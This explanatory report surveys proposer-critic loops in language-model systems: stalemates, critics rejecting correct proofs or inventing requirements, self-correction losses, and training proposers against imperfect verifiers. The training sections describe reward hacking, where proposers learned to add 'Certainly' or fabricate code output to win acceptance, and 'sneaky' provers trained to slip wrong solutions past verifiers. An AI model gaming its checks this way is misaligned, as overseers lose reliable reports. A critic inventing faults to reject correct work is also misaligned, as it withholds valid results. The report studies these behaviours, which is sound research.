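
### Four ways to get stuck

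The critic may keep rejecting a correct answer, as happened to ProofCouncil on problem 3 of First Proof's second test. The problem starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the kept ones add up to at least *p* with a probability of at least *p*. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, at least two must be kept, which happens only 35.2% of the time, so 0.4 is not one of those values.

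ProofCouncil showed that the inequality can fail for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the inequality always holds when *p* is 1/*k* for a whole number *k*, or 2/*k* for *k* of at least 6. The critic rejected every version, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three referees found the mathematics correct and new, and asked only for minor revisions. The proof lacked some citations and missed a link to a known conjecture.

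A loop can also stall because the proposer keeps patching one gap. Schmitt and colleagues describe this in ProofCouncil's development runs and call it a local minimum, the optimisation term for a point that no small change improves, although a better solution exists further away. The critic's instructions may have contributed, because they required it to list which of its earlier objections remained after each revision. This draws the proposer back to the same gap when the proof may need a different approach. A model diagnosed these stalls from the logs, so it's uncertain how often they happened.

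The critic can be right every time in such a loop. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026), about a system that runs experiments and writes research papers, describes a "self-refutation loop". The system repeatedly finds that its results don't support its hypothesis, then changes the experiment and tries again, even though the hypothesis may be false. *AstroReview* (2025), about a system that reviews and improves requests for telescope time, reports another version, in which the proposer makes almost no changes and the critic repeats almost the same comments.

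In a third kind of failure, the loop alternates between versions. *CogGen* (2026), which covers long research reports, notes that repairing one section can worsen its conflict with another, so the repairs can go on forever. ProofCouncil's rules could in principle have caused this, because its critic had to reject any proof with a gap and any proof longer than 12 pages. A proposer might fill a gap, exceed the limit, cut the explanation to fit, and then face the original objection again.

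Finally, the proposer may give up a correct answer to satisfy a wrong criticism. This isn't strictly a stalemate, because the critic often accepts the new answer and the loop ends. But like the rejections on problem 3, it starts with the critic objecting to something that was right.

### Why critics reject correct drafts

On problem 3, probably no draft could have met the critic's standard. The prompt told the critic to look for "any" issue that could affect the proof's validity, and to approve only a complete solution with no remaining gaps. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that proving it for every *p* up to 1/3 might be about as hard as a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years. The referees, by contrast, had instructions to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", even if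 it was poorly explained.

Some prompts require the critic to name a fixed number of flaws. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, had a GPT-5 model draft a plan for a software project, name exactly three flaws and revise the plan. They fixed the number so that the model couldn't return an empty critique. The same model judged the revised plan better in all ten trials, which is weak evidence because it was judging its own work. The method may suit project plans, which nearly always have three things to improve, and it stops after one revision. But a correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, 5 cents, has no flaws, so the critic would have to invent three, and a loop that ran until this critic found nothing wrong would never stop.

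*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a more neutral prompt. The critic must not assume that the answer is right or wrong, may object only if it can identify a specific error, and can reply that it found none. (The prompt still begins by telling the model that it is a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic".)

Critics also invent requirements. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often rejected correct programs, with confident explanations based on unstated requirements or speculative failures. A few of these rejections may have been fair, because the study assumed its reference programs were correct, and a written description can allow more than one behaviour. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports similar objections in economic theory. The critic mistook a difference in conventions for an error, or called for a more general result than the argument needed,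 and a person had to separate these objections from the valid ones.

A system can even reject a draft that no critic has faulted. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of proof search with several AI agents, traces one failure to two cautious rules acting together. The system counted a technical error during checking as a rejection, and it required unanimous approval. If five critics must all approve and each check has a 5% chance of crashing, 23% of correct drafts fail even when the critics make no mistakes (1 − 0.95⁵). The system also stored its critics' objections for use in later attempts, so a mistaken objection could mislead those attempts too, and an open problem has no known answer that would expose the mistake.

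### Correct answers lost to revision

The best-known early evidence comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

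| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request to find problems could be enough to push GPT-3.5 towards another option, which may explain its collapse there. The prompt's wording also made a difference. When asked to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a percentage point on GSM8K.

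Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. Using the key protected every correct answer from revision, which the models couldn't do themselves.

These models are long out of date, and later measurements mostly show smaller losses. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers. They changed 342 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 233 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.1%. In 69.6% of the cases where a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, it had criticised a fault that wasn't there.

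*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested how easily models abandon correct answers, using 20 correct answers per model. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed four of its 20 (20%) to wrong ones, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. In another experiment, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 Turbo, the harm came from a sentence telling the model that it had been wrong before. Without that sentence, criticism of the reasoning made neither model give up a correct answer. A loop might therefore lose fewer correct answers if it passed on the critic's reasons without the verdict.

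Reasoning models don't necessarily criticise themselves well either. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two downloadable models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They wrote informative critiques in only 0% and 8.5% of cases, and reviewing their answers barely changed their accuracy. *Double-Checker* then trained the models on 1,730 examples, some of which showed a critic confirming a correct answer. With up to three rounds of review, the smaller model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) had less success with models trained on critiques of other solutions. When these models reviewed their own answers, they did worse than when they answered directly, because they sometimes missed real errors and sometimes objected to correct solutions.

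Whether revision helps depends on how many answers are right to begin with. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses two probabilities. Let *c* be the chance that a correct answer survives a round of revision, and *r* the chance that a round repairs a wrong one. Then

new accuracy = accuracy × *c* + (1 − accuracy) × *r*

If *c* and *r* stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches *r* / (1 − *c* + *r*), whatever its starting point. For example, if each round preserves 95% of correct answers and repairs 20% of wrong ones, accuracy approaches 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 77% after seven rounds, but one that starts at 90% falls to 81%. The *MatSciBench* results fit this pattern. Self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where there were fewer correct answers to lose and more errors to repair.

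### Why a longer loop is no cure

Giving the loop more rounds seems like a natural response to a stalemate. Suppose a critic accepts a particular wrong draft 20% of the time, independently in each round. The chance that it accepts the draft at least once in *n* rounds is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

In this example, the chance that the critic accepts a wrong draft is 20% after one round, 49% after three, 79% after seven and 99% after 20. But if the critic rejects a correct draft because of a mistaken objection, and repeats that objection every round, the draft is never accepted, however long the loop runs.

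Real critics are somewhere in between. A critic that always gives a wrong draft the same verdict won't start accepting it in a longer loop, and a critic whose mistaken objections vary may eventually accept a correct draft. Useful criticism can also turn a wrong draft into a correct one. But if the loop stops at the first acceptance, a single lenient verdict can end it, while a strict verdict only leads to another round.

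In the theory of interactive proofs, more rounds make a false claim less likely to pass. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, cite the result that a false claim with a chance *q* of passing one round has at most a *q*ᵀ chance of passing *T* rounds. If *q* is 20%, the limit for seven rounds is about one in 78,000. This calculation assumes that the claim must pass all seven rounds, but most proposer and critic loops, including theirs, stop at the first acceptance. They acknowledge that the formal guarantees don't carry over to ordinary language models.

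### Ending the loop

The simplest way to end a stalemate is to limit the number of rounds. *SciDER* (2026), a paper on a system for data-driven research, sets a default of two retries to prevent "pathological reject cycles", while *Spark-to-Paper* allows seven cycles. ProofCouncil's developers raised their limit from 10 rounds to 200 for the last set of development runs, so in practice only the 24-hour time limit applied. A limit restricts how long the loop runs, but it doesn't determine which side was right. Because ProofCouncil returns its last draft even without approval, the limit saved the proof of problem 3 but also let through the incomplete proof of problem 10.

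A system can also stop when the drafts stop changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) represents each draft's meaning as a list of numbers, measures the distance between successive drafts, and ends the loop when the drafts are neither changing nor improving. *AstroReview* checks both the text and the critic's score, because random variation could make either look settled too early. Such rules save computation when the proposer is making only superficial edits, but they can't distinguish a proposer that is stuck from one that is right.

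To stop loops from alternating endlessly, *CogGen* accepts a set of revisions only if it raises the whole report's score by a minimum amount. If scores run from 0 to 10, the draft starts at 6 and each accepted set must add at least 0.5, the system can accept no more than eight sets. The loop must therefore end, as long as the same text always gets the same score. But a language model estimates the score, so the final report may have the highest score without being the best.

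A new critic helps if the old one keeps repeating a mistaken objection. *ARIS* (2026) describes an automated research system that lets users choose between a reviewer that remembers earlier rounds and one that starts afresh. The system also requires the proposer to try at least two different remedies before marking an objection as unresolved, which should help against repeated patching. A new critic with the same instructions may still apply the same impossible standard. ProofCouncil reset its critic every three rounds, and the critic still rejected every version of problem 3.

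Parallel attempts are better suited to a proposer that is stuck on one approach. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several proposer-critic pairs in parallel, though this would take much more compute. For questions with short answers, the system can then take a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that if revision spoils a correct answer in only one of several attempts, the others can outvote it. Discussion between the attempts may add little. When Huang and colleagues compared methods that each used nine GPT-3.5 responses per problem, a majority vote got 88.2% of GSM8K problems right, while a two-round debate between three copies of the model got 83.0%.

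An outside judge can rule on the critic's objection. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) rejects a solution only if a separate check confirms the error, and it sets an explicit limit on false rejections. Suppose a critic objects to 30% of correct drafts and 80% of wrong ones, and the judge upholds 20% of the mistaken objections and 90% of the valid ones. The false rejection rate falls from 30% to 6%, but the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 28% because the judge dismisses some valid objections. A judge is most useful when the objection is specific enough to check, as in *SciDER*, where the judge compares the critic's claims with the data. On problem 3, a judge with the critic's instructions would probably have upheld the rejection, because the proof didn't answer the whole question.

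### Answering only when the critic accepts

The system can also abstain. Sedoc and colleagues built a method around this option, called prover-verifier deliberation, in which the critic's verdict decides whether the system answers at all:

1. The proposer chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that the critic can check separately.
2. The critic accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
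3. After a challenge, the proposer defends the claim and may change its answer. If the critic reaches no verdict within a set number of turns, usually 12, the attempt counts as a rejection.
4. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the critic accepts it and the proposer never changed it. It can withhold the rest or pass them to a stronger model or a person.

The table shows coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and the accuracy of both the answers it gave and the answers it withheld. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many academic subjects. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

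| Proposer and critic | Test | Coverage | Correct among answers given | Correct among answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Same models, at least one challenge required | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
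| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

A critic can choose badly even when the answers it lets through are highly accurate. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, the system withheld 43% of its answers, and 90.7% of those were right. It lost about 39 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid about four wrong ones. Replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5 Pro and allowing up to six attempts raised the share of questions answered to 75% with the same 97.3% accuracy, but the average number of model calls per question rose from about 4 to 29. Retrying until the critic accepts also brings back the problem of the longer loop. Sedoc and colleagues warn that an answer picked from many attempts because the critic accepted it looks more reliable than it is.

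On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the ones it didn't. The researchers think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. Calculating the two accuracy figures requires an answer key, although the researchers describe the reversal as a warning sign that doesn't need one. A developer would therefore have to test the critic on similar questions with known answers before relying on its verdicts.

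A simpler method did at least as well in one comparison. Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA Diamond question eight times, and the system reported an answer only if all eight agreed. The system reported answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. It beat the stricter version of the critic on both measures, but used eight calls per question instead of about six. The two methods made partly different mistakes. On the 54% of questions where the eight answers agreed and the critic also accepted an unchanged answer, accuracy was 96.3%.

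## What happens when the proposer is trained against the critic

A critic that only selects among drafts leaves the proposer unchanged, so if it misses a certain kind of wrong answer, the harm depends on how often the proposer happens to write it. Developers also use a critic's verdicts to train the proposer to write more of what the critic accepts. This makes the critic's mistakes more dangerous, because the proposer can learn to write that kind of wrong answer every time.

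### How verdicts become rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a draft earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one training step works like this:

1. The proposer writes several drafts for the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each draft a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the draft's "advantage".
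4. The program adjusts the proposer so that drafts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose GRPO samples eight drafts and the verifier accepts two, giving each accepted draft a reward of 1 and each rejected draft 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted drafts have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. Training therefore boosts a wrong draft as much as a correct one if the verifier accepts both, and makes a correct draft less likely if the verifier rejects it. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, because the advantage calculation uses only the verdicts.

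### Random errors

Suppose the verifier makes its mistakes at random, whatever the draft looks like. A correct draft then earns, on average, one minus the false rejection rate. A wrong draft earns the false acceptance rate. The difference between the two is what the proposer can learn from:

learning signal = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A perfect verifier has a learning signal of 1. The critic in the earlier examples, which accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, has a signal of 1 − 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.6. Unlike precision, the signal doesn't depend on what share of drafts are correct. Even on hard problems, where most of the drafts this critic accepts are wrong, training on its verdicts would still push the proposer toward correct drafts.

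*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how this signal affects GRPO training. With a signal of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. At zero, correct and wrong drafts receive the same average reward, so the proposer learns nothing about correctness. Below zero, wrong drafts receive more reward on average, and training makes the proposer worse.

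In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Learning signal | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
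| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the two rows with a signal of 0.3, false acceptances seem to do somewhat more harm than false rejections. The theory predicts that any positive signal eventually leads to the same accuracy, but the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they show the slower learning but not the eventual catch-up.

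There are two other reasons to doubt that random errors only slow training. First, many developers penalise the proposer for drifting far from the original model. With such a penalty, the theory itself predicts that accuracy settles at a level that depends on the signal, and longer training won't raise it. Second, models differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped. At that error rate, the formula gives a signal of 0.4 and predicts only slower learning.

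### Errors the proposer can learn to produce

Real verifiers tend to make mistakes on drafts with particular features rather than at random, and a proposer can learn to add or avoid those features.

Suppose 20% of drafts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct draft but also any draft that contains a certain word. A draft with the word always earns a reward of 1, while a draft without it earns 0.2 on average, so training favours the word. As more drafts contain it, the false acceptance rate rises towards 100% and the learning signal falls to zero, even if it was strong at the start.

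Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the verifier made no mistakes. The errors had three kinds of effect. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate. In a plateau, it improves but stops short of that accuracy. In a collapse, it gets worse.

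| Planted error | What the proposer learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen) or to fool the language detector (OLMo) | Delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To open with the word and then do mostly correct arithmetic | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Collapse |

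False rejections did less damage than false acceptances because the proposer could avoid them only by giving a correct answer in a different form, while false acceptances left it little reason to be correct. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% without errors, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

The two words led to such different results because of the habits that came with them. Egashira and colleagues measured this with a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that drafts containing the pattern would have under a perfect verifier. It is positive if those drafts are right more often than the others. Common patterns tended to cause a plateau if the value was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative value mostly disappeared before the proposer could learn to exploit them.

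A verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted the outcome. When the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, accuracy plateaued. Accepting them on only one side caused fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because the proposer learned to aim too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier for one step in ten was enough to make improvement slower to arrive instead of levelling off, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. The proposer usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work. These results come from small models, simple arithmetic and errors that the researchers planted, and real verifiers probably have several overlapping faults.

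Some false acceptances in real verifiers are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming problems whose original tests let some wrong programs through. The share of these false acceptances didn't grow during training in any of the three model families tested, and accuracy on separate problems held up. But close to half of the reward for programs that only the weak tests accepted went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks, which the average didn't show. Language-model judges can be riskier, because some can be led to accept empty answers, and proposers trained against such a judge have ended up producing them.

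In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the proposer can find and reproduce the error. They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a proposer, 44 used a Qwen model, few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training.

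The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve even when trained with rewards that should teach them nothing. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it correctly filled in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

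### Training the critic in response

If the proposer learns to exploit the critic's mistakes, developers can use the resulting answers to train the critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an early example from OpenAI, did this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had two stages:

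1. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the provers (proposers) of earlier rounds.
2. A larger prover learned two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and the errors in those solutions became subtler. Larger verifiers were harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

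The main aim was to produce solutions that people can check. When the team trained a prover only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less reliably. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, but it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

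Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier to give the right verdict. A critic that also writes feedback can instead be rewarded when the proposer's revised answer is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found that this reward alone produces poor critics. Depending on the exact reward, the critic either let too many wrong answers stand or led the proposer to spoil too many correct ones. They therefore trained the critic's verdicts first, then rewarded successful revisions as well. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small critic trained this way gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best alternative they tried. The proposer's final accuracy improved much less, from 46.1% to 48.6%.

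### Checking whether the reported faults are real

Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness too, because a critic can correctly call a proof wrong and blame a fault that isn't there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this with a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the system in these steps:

1. Mathematicians scored proofs of contest problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
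2. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'.
3. Mathematicians then graded the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned from these grades to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.
4. The verifier trained again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. An accurate score supported by invented faults now earned little or nothing.
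5. The proposer trained against the improved verifier.

The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, so they are weaker evidence than grades from mathematicians would be.

The proposer also had to assess its own proof. Shao and colleagues added this requirement because the proposer tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof that the proposer rates as perfect therefore earns 0, while the same proof with an accurate list of its faults earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

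As the proposer improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the mathematicians took longer to label them, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to an expert.

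In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier missed a flaw in every reading, the flawed proof would enter the training data labelled as perfect.

Mathematicians graded the final results. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for university students where the best human score was 90. These were strong results in November 2025, though newer systems have done much better. They also took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Because this computation may also have raised the scores, they don't show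 how much the meta-verifier contributed.

Training without any expert labels is riskier. A common method treats the most frequent answer among many drafts as correct. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes the drafts more and more alike, so the proposer grows confident in its own mistakes. In one run with a small Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. The researchers then also trained the model to check the majority answer, and left out problems where it rejected that answer. This kept the share above 90%. The model's training as a checker also relied on majority votes, so a mistake that nearly all drafts share could presumably still pass the check.

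### The cost of never accepting a wrong step

Since false acceptances are the more harmful error, a developer might want a critic that never makes one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Verify to Amplify* how large the drawbacks of this requirement can be.

Suppose a learner has to find the one critic among 1,024 candidates that is always right, and it sees the correct verdict after giving each of its own. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, every mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects. In the worst case, each mistake then rules out only one candidate, and the learner rejects 1,023 correct steps before it finds the right critic.

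That worst case arises when only one proof is wrong and each candidate rejects a different one. A learner allowed one false acceptance can accept every proof until it accepts the wrong one. That error identifies the correct candidate, so the learner makes one mistake instead of 1,023. Other sets of candidates give less extreme results, but a small tolerance for false acceptances can sometimes prevent many false rejections.

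Balcan and colleagues also show how a good critic can help a weak proposer. A proposer that gets each step right 20% of the time completes a ten-step proof in about one of every 10 million attempts. With a perfect critic and up to 30 tries at each step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. With a learned critic, the system sometimes gives a wrong proof and sometimes answers "I don't know". Their upper bound on the share of wrong proofs depends only on the critic's false acceptances, while false rejections add to the upper bound on "I don't know" answers.

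The guarantee requires training the critic on its own exchanges with the proposer. Transcripts of a perfect critic aren't enough, because a perfect critic never rejects a correct step, so they contain no examples of what the proposer does after an unfair rejection. After one, the proposer might switch to a kind of mistake that the new critic has never seen and might accept. The guarantee also requires that one of the candidate critics is always right, which nobody can count on in practice.

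### Optimising both sides

Training the critic along with the proposer, instead of keeping it fixed, might make it harder to exploit. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for evidence of this in an experiment published on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. Full training would have been expensive, so the group imitated it by selecting from many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model acted as judge and estimated the chance that the solution was right. The researchers optimised the proposer by picking solutions that the judge rated highly, and the critic by picking the critiques that lowered the judge's rating most.

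The main tests used 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, proofs in Lean, and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test. With no critic, optimising the proposer raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. But on the programming problems, the judge's ratings rose while accuracy fell, so optimisation favoured solutions that only looked right. Adding a critic reduced this effect on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, and accuracy improved.

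Optimising the critic as well made no clear difference. An ordinary critique seemed about as useful as the most damaging of ten critiques. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped with the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from training both sides. The sample was small, and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter. The researchers also turned off the model's reasoning to save money. As a result, critics often alleged several faults and withdrew them before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't reveal a trick that a proposer might learn in training and use on every question.

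## When a passed check gives false security

A critic's approval also changes what people do with an answer. Someone who sees that an answer has passed a check may read it less closely, act on it sooner, or use it where a mistake would be more serious. A weak critic can therefore do more harm than no critic, even if it removes most of the wrong answers.

Suppose 10% of a proposer's answers are wrong, a reader fails to notice 20% of the wrong ones, and acting on a wrong answer costs $1,000. The expected harm is 0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000, or $20 per answer. The critic from the earlier examples accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 810 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, so wrong answers fall from 10% to 3.6% of those the reader sees. The effect on harm depends on how carefully the reader checks the accepted answers.

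| Situation | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers the reader misses | Cost of acting on one | Expected harm per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 10% | 20% | $1,000 | $20 |
| Critic, same reader and same use | 3.6% | 20% | $1,000 | $7 |
| Critic, less careful reader | 3.6% | 80% | $1,000 | $29 |
| Critic, riskier use | 3.6% | 20% | $5,000 | $36 |

The critic cuts the error rate by a factor of 2.8. This benefit is lost if the reader's miss rate, multiplied by the harm from each mistake, rises by more than the same factor. If the harm per mistake stays the same, that happens when the reader misses more than 56% of wrong answers.

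The reader doesn't have to become lazy for this to happen. Errors that get past a critic are probably harder to see than average, so someone who reads as carefully as before may still miss a larger share. Acting sooner can also raise the cost. If other people usually find a serious mistake within a week, someone who waits a week avoids most of the damage. (The calculation leaves out the time that the reader saves, which may be worth some extra harm.)

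### What critics do to their readers

In early experiments, critics helped people find errors. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that others had planted to mislead them.

CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

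In both experiments, the critic pointed to possible faults that people could check. We can't infer from these results what people do when a critic finds no fault in a wrong answer, because an approval gives them nothing to check.

In a 2025 study, Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, which suggests that they may have checked it less. This is a correlation based on self-reports, and some of them may have been right to check less.

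Budzyń and colleagues directly measured the behaviour of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a different kind of AI, a system for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the system, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the system and looked less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed.

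There is little evidence on whether approval from a language-model critic gives people false security. None of these four studies showed people the same wrong answer with and without a critic's approval and measured how often they noticed the mistake. That experiment would measure the most important figure in the table above, the reader's miss rate after an approval. Ideally, it would also record how long people spent checking and what they were willing to use the answer for.

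Readers may also mistake a polished answer for a checked one. *Theorist Toolbox* compares three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on one problem in economic theory: a single careful pass, a contest with a second model that tried to refute the results, and a team of agents with a reviewer. The single pass produced the most finished-looking paper but had no second opinion and no numerical check. The team's paper looked the least finished because the team marked the steps it hadn't proved. A reader judging by appearance would have trusted the least-checked result most, although one person ran the comparison on a single problem and nobody measured how readers responded.

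### What OpenAI's withdrawn papers had passed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on.

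The three papers look like wrong answers that a critic had approved, but whether they were depends on which checks they had passed. The strongest check anyone had applied to the collection was Lean. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, the company said it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. They added that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. (The later review by Xena found that some of them didn't match the papers' main theorems.)

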